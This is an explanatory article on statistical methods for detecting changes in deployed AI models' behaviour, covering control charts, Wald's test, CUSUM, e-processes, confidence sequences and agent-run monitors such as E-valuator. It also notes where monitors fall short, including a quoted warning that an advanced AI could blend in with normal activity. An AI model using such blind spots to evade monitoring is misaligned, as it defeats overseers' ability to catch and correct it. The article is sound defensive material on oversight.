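# Real-time anomaly detection for AI model behaviour: detection delay and statistical reliability

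## What does it mean to watch a model's behaviour in real time?

Real-time monitoring of an AI model means checking its outputs while it is running, soon enough for someone to act on what the check finds. It complements pre-release testing, in which developers give the model a fixed set of tasks and grade the results once. Monitoring continues for as long as the model runs, and each check can use only the outputs produced so far. Operators monitor chat assistants, agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools) and, in some companies, models still in training.

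Most of the statistics comes from factory quality control, where an inspector wants to detect when a machine has slipped out of adjustment before it spoils much of the output. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that deployed language models need the same kind of monitoring. A model that performed well at release may stop doing so because users bring new kinds of prompts, the documents the system searches change, the developer updates the model, or people attack it. Xie therefore shifts the question after release from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

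### The parts of a monitor

Suppose a company runs a public assistant. A classifier, a second and smaller model, reads each reply and flags the ones that seem to break the company's rules. It normally flags 1% of replies. Some of those replies do break the rules, and others are the classifier's mistakes. The company tolerates both, but wants to know whether the rate rises.

Real-time monitoring uses a stream of outputs, in this case the assistant's replies in the order it produces them. Xie records each completed interaction as a prompt with its context, a response, and any feedback a user or tool returned afterwards. Xie puts this visible record ahead of the model's internal activity because internal activity takes a different form in every model and outside operators often can't access it.

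For each interaction, the monitor computes a behaviour score, a number that summarises the property of interest. For the assistant, the score is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for any other. The score could instead be a measure of how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy, a count of human corrections, or the error rate within one group of users. The monitor can detect only changes that affect the chosen score. If the assistant starts to give wrong drug doses in polite language, the classifier may flag nothing, and no statistical method applied to the flags will then detect the problem.

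The baseline is the distribution of scores under normal behaviour, which in the example is a 1% chance of a flag on each reply. The operator has to estimate it from a period that seems to have been normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows a simple way to set limits from such a period, adapted from factory control charts to groups of interacting AI agents. The method computes the mean and standard deviation of a reference set of past observations, then draws control limits a chosen number of standard deviations above and below the mean. The reference set can stay fixed or move forward in time so that the limits follow gradual drift.

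A decision rule then uses the scores and the baseline to decide whether to raise an alarm. On a control chart, a new value outside the limits raises the alarm. The assistant's operator could count flags in batches of 1,000 replies. A normal batch contains 10 flags on average, with a standard deviation of just over 3. An upper limit three standard deviations above the average is 19.4, so a batch with 20 or more flags raises the alarm.

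Last comes the alarm itself, which Xie describes as a stopping time:

τ = the smallest t for which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

Here Z₁ to Zₜ are the scores up to time t, W is a statistic computed from them, and b is a threshold. The operator sets b high enough to limit false alarms while behaviour is normal. Because the alarm time is a "stopping time", whether the alarm sounds at time t can depend only on the scores up to t. An analyst with the complete log can often date a change more precisely by comparing what came before it with what came after, but by then the misbehaviour may be over. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes the alarm as a signal that stays at 0 while the observations fit the model of normal behaviour and switches to 1 when they no longer do, so the alarm time is the first time the signal equals 1.

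### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers use "anomaly detection" for three different tasks, and only one of them involves a wait for more data.

One task is to spot a single odd output by comparing it with examples trusted to be normal, without a description of what misbehaviour looks like. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method for this and tests it mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on certain inputs. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and, after each one, records the model's loss, a measure of error, on both the trusted examples and the output under test. If the model produced that output by its usual internal route, the losses should rise and fall together. If they do not, the method flags the output.

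*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) does something comparable for agents. A small network learns from 5,752 normal action sequences which plans suit which tasks and how a coherent plan unfolds, then flags sequences that fit badly. The method still relies on some knowledge of misbehaviour, because Advani set the alarm threshold using artificial errors that GPT-5 had inserted into normal sequences.

Recognising known kinds of misbehaviour is a different task from anomaly detection, although it often goes by the same name. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, call their problem anomaly detection, but their detector learns from labelled errors. They took sound agent runs and inserted faults of three chosen types: failed tasks, wasted steps, and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. The resulting dataset had 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty, and they used most of it to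 train a model that outputs whether a run contains a fault and at which step the fault began. The training data doesn't cover other types of fault.

Security engineers have long faced this choice. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to use public information to detect a loss of control over AI, considered anomaly detection the best available way to catch threats that nobody has seen before, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity. According to the interviews, anomaly detection also has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where human-written signatures of known attacks have historically worked better than automatic anomaly flags.

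The assistant's operator has a third job, which is to notice when the rate of flagged replies shifts. This can happen without any single reply looking unusual, because flagged replies also occur in normal operation.

Evidence accumulates only in this last case. When the question is whether one particular reply is harmful, the detector has all its evidence once the reply is complete, and later replies to other users add nothing. Detecting a change in a rate takes many replies, and a hundred is usually too few to tell whether the assistant's rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. At 1%, a hundred replies will contain three or more flags about 8% of the time by chance, and at 2%, they will contain one flag or none about 40% of the time.

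But weak evidence from individual replies adds up. A flagged reply is twice as probable under a 2% rate as under a 1% rate, and an unflagged reply is slightly less probable (0.98 against 0.99). If the replies are independent, the product of these ratios tends to grow as replies accumulate when the true rate is 2%, and to shrink when it is 1%. A single harmful act doesn't provide a series of ratios to multiply, so detecting it requires other methods.

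### Where to read the stream

An "observation" can be part of a word or several hours of service, depending on the level at which the monitor reads the stream.

The finest level of monitoring in common use is the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) looks for the point in a reply at which a model starts to make things up. The method scores each token using statistics of the text, a check on whether one passage supports another, and the probabilities the generating model assigned to its words. It can then raise an alarm while the reader is still receiving the reply.

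For agents, the natural unit to monitor is a step, which consists of some reasoning, a tool call and its result. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guardrail model checks whether a planned tool call is unsafe before the agent makes it. The check uses the user's request, the steps so far, the planned call and, where available, the tool's specification.

The running example works at the level of the interaction, with one score for each completed reply.

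A monitor can also watch a whole service. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends the same prompts to a model provider, typically every few hours. Each round consists of 800 short requests. The system converts the answers into vectors, measures how far their distribution is from that of a baseline round, and adds up the evidence over successive rounds. When the total passes a threshold, the system records a change and uses the latest round as the new baseline. This can reveal that a provider has swapped in a compressed version of the model, which a user reading individual answers might never notice.

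The level of observation determines how much time a given number of observations takes. Ten tokens take a moment to generate, while ten rounds of Stability Monitor take more than a day.

### False alarms, misses and delay

A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong. A miss is a change or a failure that raises no alarm. Power is the probability that a test detects a lasting change when there is one. For single failures, this probability is usually called recall.

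A false-alarm rate means little unless it is clear whether the rate is per token or per reply. The replies in Itkin's data run to about 120 tokens, and a monitor can raise a false alarm at any of them. If false alarms were independent across tokens, a monitor with a rate of 1% per token would raise at least one in about 70% of faultless replies. Itkin calculates that the rate per token has to be near one in 10,000 to keep false alarms to 1% of replies.

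Engineers often report the inverse of the false alarm rate, called the average run length, which is the mean number of observations between false alarms while behaviour is normal. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the standard example. If the data are normally distributed, a point falls outside limits of three standard deviations with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 points. Flag counts are skewed, so they do not quite follow a normal distribution. For the assistant, a batch reaches 20 flags about 0.33% of the time when behaviour is normal, so the average run length is roughly 300 batches, or 300,000 replies.

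One reason to prefer this measure to a plain probability of false alarm is that the probability of a rule firing before the change depends on when the change comes, as *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) points out. If the change comes late enough, almost any useful rule will have fired falsely at least once. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* requires a stricter guarantee, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

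Detection delay runs from the onset, when the change or failure begins, to the alarm. If the assistant's flag rate doubles to 2% at the start of a batch, each batch from then on has a little over an even chance of reaching 20 flags, which is the rule's power on one batch. The alarm comes after about two batches on average, so the detection delay is about 2,000 replies. An average delay can mislead if it leaves out the changes that the monitor missed.

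### Where the time goes

The time between the start of anomalous behaviour and an effective response has three parts: waiting for enough evidence, computing the anomaly score, and reviewing the alarm and acting on it.

Computing the score can take milliseconds, most of a second, or longer. Advani's small network takes 32 milliseconds to score an agent's plan on a graphics processor, while the language models Advani tried as judges took 557 to 892 milliseconds. The difference matters if an agent has to pause for a check before each action. It hardly matters to the operator of the assistant, because two batches take four hours to arrive at 500 replies an hour, and a faster classifier would shorten that by less than a second.

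Review can take much longer than scoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's own training runs and evaluations. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of activity. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, the two targets allow about an hour for review.

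Better hardware shortens scoring time, and more reviewers or an automatic stop shorten response time, but neither shortens the wait for evidence. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens that wait but causes more false alarms, until staff stop taking the alarm seriously. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets misbehaviour continue for longer, and a small rise in its rate, say from 1% to 1.2%, may go unnoticed for a very long time. A score that separates normal from changed behaviour more sharply eases this trade-off because each observation carries more evidence. Still, for any given score and false alarm rate, no decision rule can reduce the average delay below a certain minimum.

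## Why does repeated checking cause false alarms, and which tests avoid it?

Testing more often can reveal a change sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose the assistant's operator tests each hour's replies separately, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. False alarms accumulate over the hours as they do over the tokens of a reply, so the operator gets at least one on 71% of normal days (1 − 0.95²⁴).

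The actual figure for the assistant is a little lower because flags come in whole numbers. The assistant produces 500 replies an hour, which raise 5 flags on average. An alarm threshold of 9 flags would cause a false alarm in 6.7% of normal hours, so the operator has to set it at 10, which lowers the rate to 3.1%. That still produces at least one false alarm on 53% of normal days.

### Testing the same data again

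Hourly tests also waste evidence, because each one ignores the hours before it. The operator could instead test all the replies since monitoring began and repeat the test as new ones arrive. Statisticians call each analysis a look. False alarms still build up, but more slowly than with fresh data, because successive looks share most of their data. The statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rates in 1969 for normally distributed data. The right-hand column below gives their figures as they appear in Daniël Lakens's textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* and in Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*.

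| Number of looks, each at 5% | At least one false alarm, fresh data each time | At least one false alarm, accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% |

The false-alarm rate starts lower for yes-or-no data, partly because the first few observations can't produce a significant result. Ludbrook gives rates of 11% after 20 looks and 23% after 100.

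The right-hand column keeps rising towards 100% because a monitor that runs forever will eventually cross the line. At each look, the test measures how many standard deviations the running total is from its expected value. That distance changes little between consecutive looks, but it drifts as new data outweigh the old, at a speed that depends on the amount of new data relative to the old. Each doubling of the data therefore brings roughly the same chance of crossing the line for a monitor that has not yet alarmed, about 8% between 100 and 1,000 looks.

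People make this mistake without meaning to. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about it to 1940, when William Feller noticed the problem in research on extrasensory perception. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. An operator who watches a dashboard and investigates whenever the line looks high is doing much the same thing.

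### Dividing the error among the looks

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. If each of 24 hourly tests has a false-alarm rate of 5% divided by 24, or 0.21%, then at most 5% of normal days will contain a false alarm.

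Lowering the hourly test's significance level from 5% to 0.21% reduces its power, because the alarm threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the 5% test would detect a given rise in the flag rate 80% of the time, the 0.21% test would detect it only 35% of the time. The average wait for an alarm would grow from 1.25 hours to 2.8 hours.

Dividing a 5% overall false-alarm rate equally among ten looks would allow 0.5% at each. With accumulating data, the operator can allow more than that because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed in 1974 that allowing 1.07% at each look kept the overall rate at 5% in the case he studied. Using the same level at every look is now known as Pocock's rule.

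Planning for repeated analyses increases the largest sample a trial may need. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, describes a trial designed to have 90% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. With a single analysis at the end, the trial needs 168 patients. With up to ten analyses under Pocock's rule, it may need 220. However, repeated analyses allow the trial to stop early. With three analyses, the largest possible sample is 15% bigger than with one, but the average sample is 28% smaller if the effect is as large as the planners assumed.

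The shares need not be equal. The O'Brien-Fleming rule keeps most of the error for the end. Over five looks, its significance level rises from 0.0005% at the first to 4.17% at the last. The rule loses little power at the last look but will miss all but the most extreme effects at early looks, so it suits a drug trial better than a monitor meant to detect a large change quickly.

These rules require the analyst to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. Lan and DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with alpha spending, in which the analyst decides beforehand how fast to use up the permitted error. The analyst can then look at any time, but the decision to look must not depend on the data, as Lakens points out in *Sequential Analysis*. An operator who checks more often after a suspicious hour breaks that condition.

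The checks on a deployed assistant also have no set end. The operator could still keep the total probability of a false alarm at 5% by allotting half of it to the first day, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. But by the tenth day the allowed probability is only about 1 in 20,000, which leaves the test almost no power to detect a real change.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. The test updates one number after every observation and stops when that number is large enough or small enough, so it needs no schedule of looks and no shares. US officials thought the savings in inspection so useful that they restricted the work until the war ended.

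The number is the likelihood ratio, the product of ratios that appeared earlier in the comparison of a 1% and a 2% flag rate:

Λₙ = [p₁(X₁) / p₀(X₁)] × … × [p₁(Xₙ) / p₀(Xₙ)]

Here p₀ is the probability of a score under the baseline and p₁ is its probability after the change the operator wants to detect. For the assistant, a flagged reply doubles Λ and an unflagged one lowers it by about 1%. The test raises an alarm when Λ reaches an upper threshold B, classifies behaviour as normal when Λ falls to a lower threshold A, and otherwise waits for another reply.

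Let α be the permitted probability of a false alarm and β the permitted probability of a miss. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short argument that links them to the thresholds. Consider every sequence of replies that ends in an alarm. Since Λ has reached B, each of these sequences is at least B times as probable after the change as under the baseline. Add up the probabilities of all such sequences. After the change they total 1 − β, and under the baseline they total α, so 1 − β must be at least B times α. The same reasoning, applied to the sequences that end at the lower threshold, shows that β is at most A times (1 − α). Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, which gives

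B = (1 − β) / α and A = β / (1 − α)

With both error rates set at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19. Five flags in quick succession at the start of the test raise an alarm, because 2⁵ is 32, which is above B. About 290 unflagged replies in a row end the test with a result of normal.

To find how long the test takes, it helps to switch to logarithms, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. A flag adds 0.693 and an unflagged reply subtracts 0.01015. If the true rate is 2%, the average gain per reply is

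0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015 = 0.0039

When the behaviour has changed, the average gain per reply is 0.0039 nats (units of natural logarithm), which is the divergence between the changed behaviour and the baseline. The test then stops at about +2.94 (the logarithm of 19) with probability 95% and at about −2.94 with probability 5%, so the average total at the end is 2.65. By Wald's identity, this total equals the average number of replies times the average gain per reply, so the test takes an average of 2.65 / 0.0039, or about 680 replies. If the rate is still 1%, the average loss per reply is 0.0031 and the test takes about 850 replies on average.

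A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs about 1,550 replies, because it cannot stop early even when the first replies are enough to decide. At 500 replies an hour, the operator waits a little over 80 minutes on average with Wald's test and more than three hours with the fixed-sample test.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, either when the baseline is true or when the change has happened. *The sequential probability ratio test* describes this result as unexpectedly strong, because one might expect a test to be able to shorten the wait in one case by lengthening it in the other.

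The result covers only the two rates that the operator named. If the true rate is about 1.44%, the effects of flagged and unflagged replies on Λ cancel out on average, and the test takes a mean of about 1,230 replies, with some runs taking far longer. The calculation also assumes that replies are independent, which is often untrue of real traffic.

Treating the inequalities as equalities introduces another small inaccuracy. Because a flag doubles Λ, the ratio usually jumps past 19. This overshoot adds fewer than 200 replies to the average of 680. It also means that Wald's thresholds don't quite guarantee the stated errors. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that the thresholds guarantee only that the two errors add up to no more than α + β, so one can slightly exceed its limit. Thresholds of 1/α and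 β, which are 20 and 1/20 here, guarantee both limits.

### Betting against the baseline

A final verdict of normal is of little use in monitoring, because the assistant could change an hour later. If the operator restarts the test after each such verdict, each restart carries a new 5% risk of a false alarm. With a restart about every 850 replies, the monitor raises a false alarm roughly every 17,000 replies, or every 34 hours.

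The operator could instead drop the lower threshold, keep the test running, and alarm only if Λ reaches 20. If the flag rate stays at 1%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Ramdas and colleagues use the example of a gambler to explain how this limit can hold despite the false alarms in the table of repeated looks.

The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the flag rate is 1%. Before each reply, the gambler stakes everything on a ticket that pays double if the classifier flags the reply and pays back 0.98/0.99 of the stake if it does not. Under the baseline, the expected payout per dollar is

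0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

so the bet is fair. The gambler's wealth after n replies is exactly Λₙ. If the flag rate really is 1%, no choice of when to stop can turn fair bets into an expected profit. If the rate is 2%, the same tickets are worth more than they cost, and the wealth tends to grow.

An e-process is any running measure of evidence that starts at one, never goes negative, and under the baseline has an expected value of at most one no matter when the operator stops. Λ is the simplest example.

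The alarm threshold follows from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the gambler will quit on reaching 20 dollars or after a million replies, whichever comes first. The bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth on quitting is the one dollar they started with. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars with probability p, those cases contribute at least 20p dollars to the expected wealth, and the other cases can't reduce it because the gambler can't go into debt. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 1/20. The same argument works for any number of replies, so the limit holds for any length of time. To keep the false alarm probability at or below α, the threshold is 1/α dollars.

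The gambler's wealth tends to shrink while the baseline holds, so late false alarms become less and less likely. A repeated 5% test has no such protection because its alarm line stays the same number of standard deviations from the expected total, and random drift carries the total across it repeatedly.

If the rate is 2% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after about 770 replies on average, ignoring overshoot. That is slightly longer than Wald's test takes with both thresholds, but this version always detects such a change eventually. Fischer and Ramdas raise each payout as far as the guarantee allows, because any wealth beyond 1/α at the moment of alarm is of no use. Their version never stops later than the original and often stops sooner.

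The operator still has to choose which rate to bet on. Bets designed for a jump to 5% would turn the starting dollar into $20 in about 73 replies if the rate did jump to 5%. If it rose only to 2%, they would lose money on average and might never raise an alarm. The usual solution is to split the dollar among several bets, such as a third each on 1.5%, 2% and 5%. The total is then always at least a third of what the best bet would have earned with the whole dollar. If the true rate is 2%, the split takes at most about 280 more replies on average to raise an alarm than betting the whole dollar on 2%.

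The guarantee also holds for normal flag rates below 1%, because the tickets are then worth less than they cost, but not for rates above 1%. If the operator assumes a rate of 1% and it is really 1.1%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm roughly doubles.

A more serious drawback affects services that have run well for a long time. Over 10,000 normal replies, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by about 31 on average. If the rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 8,000 replies, or 16 hours of traffic, just to get back to one dollar. A CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting the evidence whenever it falls below its starting value, but it gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms.

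### Estimating the rate while watching it

An alarm indicates that the flag rate has probably risen, but not by how much. Operators usually estimate that with a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate in 95% of samples of a size chosen beforehand. Recomputing the interval every hour brings back the problem of repeated checking, because eventually one of the intervals will exclude the true rate.

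A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore check it at any time and stop for any reason. The operator can also use it as a test by raising an alarm when the lower end of an interval rises above 1%.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula for scores that vary no more widely than a standard normal variable. After t observations, the range is

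average ± 1.7 × √[ (log log 2t + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / t ]

At 10,000 observations and α = 5%, this interval is the average plus or minus 0.042, about twice as wide as the ordinary interval, which is plus or minus 0.020. The log log 2t term corrects for checking indefinitely, and it grows extremely slowly. With more careful tuning, Howard and colleagues keep the width within a factor of two of the ordinary interval's while the sample grows 100,000-fold.

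For rare flags, the choice of formula matters more than this factor of two. A formula based only on the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1 has to allow for flags varying as much as a coin toss. After 10,000 replies, its interval for the assistant's flag rate would extend 2.1 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 1% from 2%. The ordinary interval would extend about 0.2 points either way. Howard and colleagues also supply a version that estimates the variance from the data, and monitoring rare events requires a version of this kind.

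In other applications, methods that allow repeated checking have given intervals or limits about twice as large as ordinary ones, or larger. In a simulation of experiments that vary a treatment over time, *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reports an average width of 11.56 for the confidence sequence against 5.61 for the ordinary interval, and power of 79% against 90%. However, the confidence sequence let the experimenter stop after about 70 periods on average instead of 190. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, computes upper limits both ways on the same data. For one of its rates, the limit is 6.6% if the sample size is fixed in advance and 19.2% if sampling can stop at any time.

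The always-valid method looks worse when the operator needs an interval of a particular width. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a method whose intervals are twice as wide needs four times as much data to reach the same width. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) finds that the always-valid method needs two to seven times as much data as a method designed to stop at a set width.

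Much of a confidence sequence's extra width comes from covering checks that nobody will make. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, observe that an ordinary interval allots its whole error probability to one sample size, while a confidence sequence spreads it over infinitely many. Their intervals are valid only between a chosen start and a chosen end, and are narrower than a confidence sequence over that range. The guarantee is approximate and requires a large starting sample. The method would suit an operator who plans to re-estimate the baseline every month and so needs no protection beyond the next re-estimate.

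### Stopping failing agent runs early

The likelihood ratio was easy to compute for the assistant's flags because both rates were known. For an agent, nobody knows the distribution of behaviour scores in advance. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn the ratio from examples while still limiting false alarms.

Their monitor tracks a single run of an agent. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores the run so far, typically by estimating the probability that it will end in a correct answer. The baseline is the distribution of scores in runs that succeed. A false alarm therefore means stopping a run that would have succeeded, and power is the share of failing runs that the monitor stops.

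Stopping a run whenever the verifier puts its chance of success below 5% does not hold the false-alarm rate to 5%, even if the estimates are accurate. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that score low enough to be stopped, and the verifier estimates only how likely a run with a given score is to succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues construct an example in which a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. The low-scoring group is so much larger that it produces about half of the successes, so a rule that stops every run scored at 1% or less stops about half of all successful runs.

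E-valuator works with the second quantity. At each step it estimates the ratio

Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in failing runs) / (probability of the scores so far in successful runs)

The method learns this ratio by training a simple classifier (logistic regression) for each step on past runs with known outcomes. The classifier predicts success or failure from the scores so far. Multiplying the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of success gives an estimate of Mₜ. Because the ratio uses the whole sequence of scores, the method doesn't need to assume that the steps are independent.

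E-valuator takes its threshold from a separate set of past runs because the estimates are not exact. If they were, Mₜ would be an e-process and the threshold 1/α would be enough. For each successful run in the set, E-valuator records the highest value that Mₜ reached at any step. A new successful run raises a false alarm only if its own highest value exceeds the threshold, so checking at every step is equivalent to making one comparison per run. E-valuator sets the threshold near the top of these recorded values, with a margin in case the set is unrepresentative.

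The margin sets a minimum on the number of successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues give 90% of the permitted error to false alarms and 10% to the risk of an unlucky calibration set, so a total of 5% splits into 4.5% and 0.5%. With n successful runs, the probability that even the largest recorded maximum is too low to serve as a threshold can be as high as 0.955ⁿ. Keeping this to 0.5% or less takes at least 116 runs. With fewer, the method sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm. For a total error of 1%, the minimum rises to 765. The method also needs other runs, both successful and failed, to learn the ratios, and the experiments used half of the calibration data for this.

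Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six datasets: three mathematics sets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering sets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call software tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers separated successful from failing runs only modestly, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

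On HotpotQA, with a permitted error of 40%, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Failing runs stopped (power) | Successful runs stopped (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's score, alarm below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from calibration maxima | 36% | 12% |
| Learned ratio, threshold based on Ville's result | 84% | 41% |

The raw verifier stopped slightly more failing runs but also most of the successful ones. With a properly calibrated threshold, it raised few false alarms but lost more than half of its power, so the learned ratio contributes something beyond the threshold. In the last row, an operator relies on a threshold of about 1/α with an estimated ratio. This version exceeded its false-alarm limit only slightly on HotpotQA, but it also exceeded the limit on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME.

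E-valuator was also faster. On MATH, with a permitted error of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average to detect a failing run, while every competing method took at least 6.8. In a related comparison on MATH, stopping runs early with E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The verifier-based methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step, so E-valuator was fast partly because the agent went wrong immediately on some problems.

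Permitted error rates of 30% and 40% are very high for a monitor. They may be acceptable for saving computing costs, because the operator can rerun the task, but a safety team could hardly investigate false alarms on three in ten successful runs. Even at 5%, a service with 1,000 successful runs a day could produce 50 false alarms a day, because the limit applies to each run separately. The experiments tested detection of wrong answers. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful behaviour as a future use, but an operator would need enough labelled examples of harmful runs to learn the ratio.

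The guarantee covers only new successful runs from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. It is also an average over that distribution, so the monitor can stop far more than the permitted share of successful runs on an unusually hard type of task if it stops fewer on other tasks. A new version of the agent, a different verifier or a shift in user requests can change the maxima that successful runs reach. The operator then has to collect and label at least another 116 successful runs before the 5% limit applies again.

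## How quickly can a change be detected for a given rate of false alarms?

E-valuator evaluates each agent run separately, from its first step. A deployed assistant produces one continuous stream of replies, and its behaviour may be normal for months before it changes. Wald's test compares two hypotheses: that the flag rate has been 1% since the first reply, or that it has been 2% throughout. Neither hypothesis describes a stream with 40,000 normal replies followed by 500 at the higher rate. The operator doesn't know when a change will come, so a change detector has to allow for one starting at any reply.

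To react equally fast whenever a change begins, a monitor has to base its alarms on recent replies alone. Normal behaviour will eventually produce a cluster of flags by chance, so such a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. The operator therefore can't limit the probability of ever getting a false alarm, and instead controls the average run length, which is the mean number of replies before one occurs. False alarms arrive at roughly random times, so with an average run length of a million, there is about a 10% chance of one in the first 100,000 replies and a 63% chance of one in the first million.

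### The CUSUM

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the standard method in 1954. The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the same evidence as Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero:

W₀ = 0, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log [p₁(Xₙ) / p₀(Xₙ)])

It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold h.

The made-up sequence below shows a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 1% to 10%, which makes its steps large enough to follow by hand. A flagged reply adds 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) and an unflagged one subtracts 0.095. The threshold is 7.

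| Replies | Classifier's result | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | no flags | 0 |
| 21 | flag | 2.30 |
| 22–50 | no flags | 0 |
| 51 | flag | 2.30 |
| 52–56 | no flags | 1.83 |
| 57 | flag | 4.13 |
| 58–64 | no flags | 3.46 |
| 65 | flag | 5.76 |
| 66–67 | no flags | 5.57 |
| 68 | flag | 7.88 (alarm) |

The flag at reply 21 had no lasting effect, because 25 unflagged replies brought the sum back to zero. Four flags within 18 replies then pushed it over the threshold. Without the reset, the total would have been −2.37 after reply 50 and only 5.51 at reply 68, too low to raise an alarm. The reset matters more after a longer normal period, because a total without it keeps falling, while a CUSUM never falls below zero.

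The CUSUM equals the plain running total minus the lowest value that total has reached, so it measures the evidence for a change starting at whichever reply makes that evidence strongest. In the table, that is reply 51. After an alarm, the operator can roughly estimate when the change began from the end of the CUSUM's last stretch at zero.

A CUSUM with the same average run length as the control chart on batches of 1,000 replies detects a doubling of the flag rate in about 1,500 replies, compared with 2,000 for the chart. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weakness of such charts to the information they lose by ignoring earlier observations. However, for a given false-alarm rate, the charts give the best chance of an alarm on the first observation (or batch) after the change.

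### Divergence and Lorden's bound

After a change, the sum climbs at an average rate equal to the divergence between the changed behaviour and the baseline:

D₁ = sum over all possible scores x of p₁(x) × log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)]

For a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2%, D₁ is 0.0039 nats per reply. Swapping p₀ and p₁ in the formula gives D₀, the average rate at which evidence for a change shrinks while behaviour is normal, which is 0.0031 here. For small changes, D₀ and D₁ are nearly equal, and both are close to (p₁ − p₀)² / [2p₀(1 − p₀)], where p₀ and p₁ now stand for the flag rates before and after the change. Halving a small rise therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The divergence also depends on the baseline flag rate. A rise from 20% to 21% has less than a tenth of the divergence of a rise from 1% to 2%, because one extra flag per hundred replies is harder to notice when there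 are normally twenty than when there is normally one.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the divergence limits how fast any detector can be. If γ is the average run length, the shortest possible delay is about

log γ / D₁

Itkin, who applies the bound to the onset of hallucinations, interprets the delay as log γ divided by D₁, where log γ is the evidence the detector has to collect, in nats, and D₁ is the evidence each observation supplies. The logarithm arises because strong evidence is rare under normal behaviour. By Ville's result, a bet against the baseline multiplies its stake by γ with probability at most 1/γ. To make false alarms ten times rarer, the operator only has to raise the threshold by log 10, or 2.3 nats. At 0.0039 nats per reply, that adds about 590 replies to the delay.

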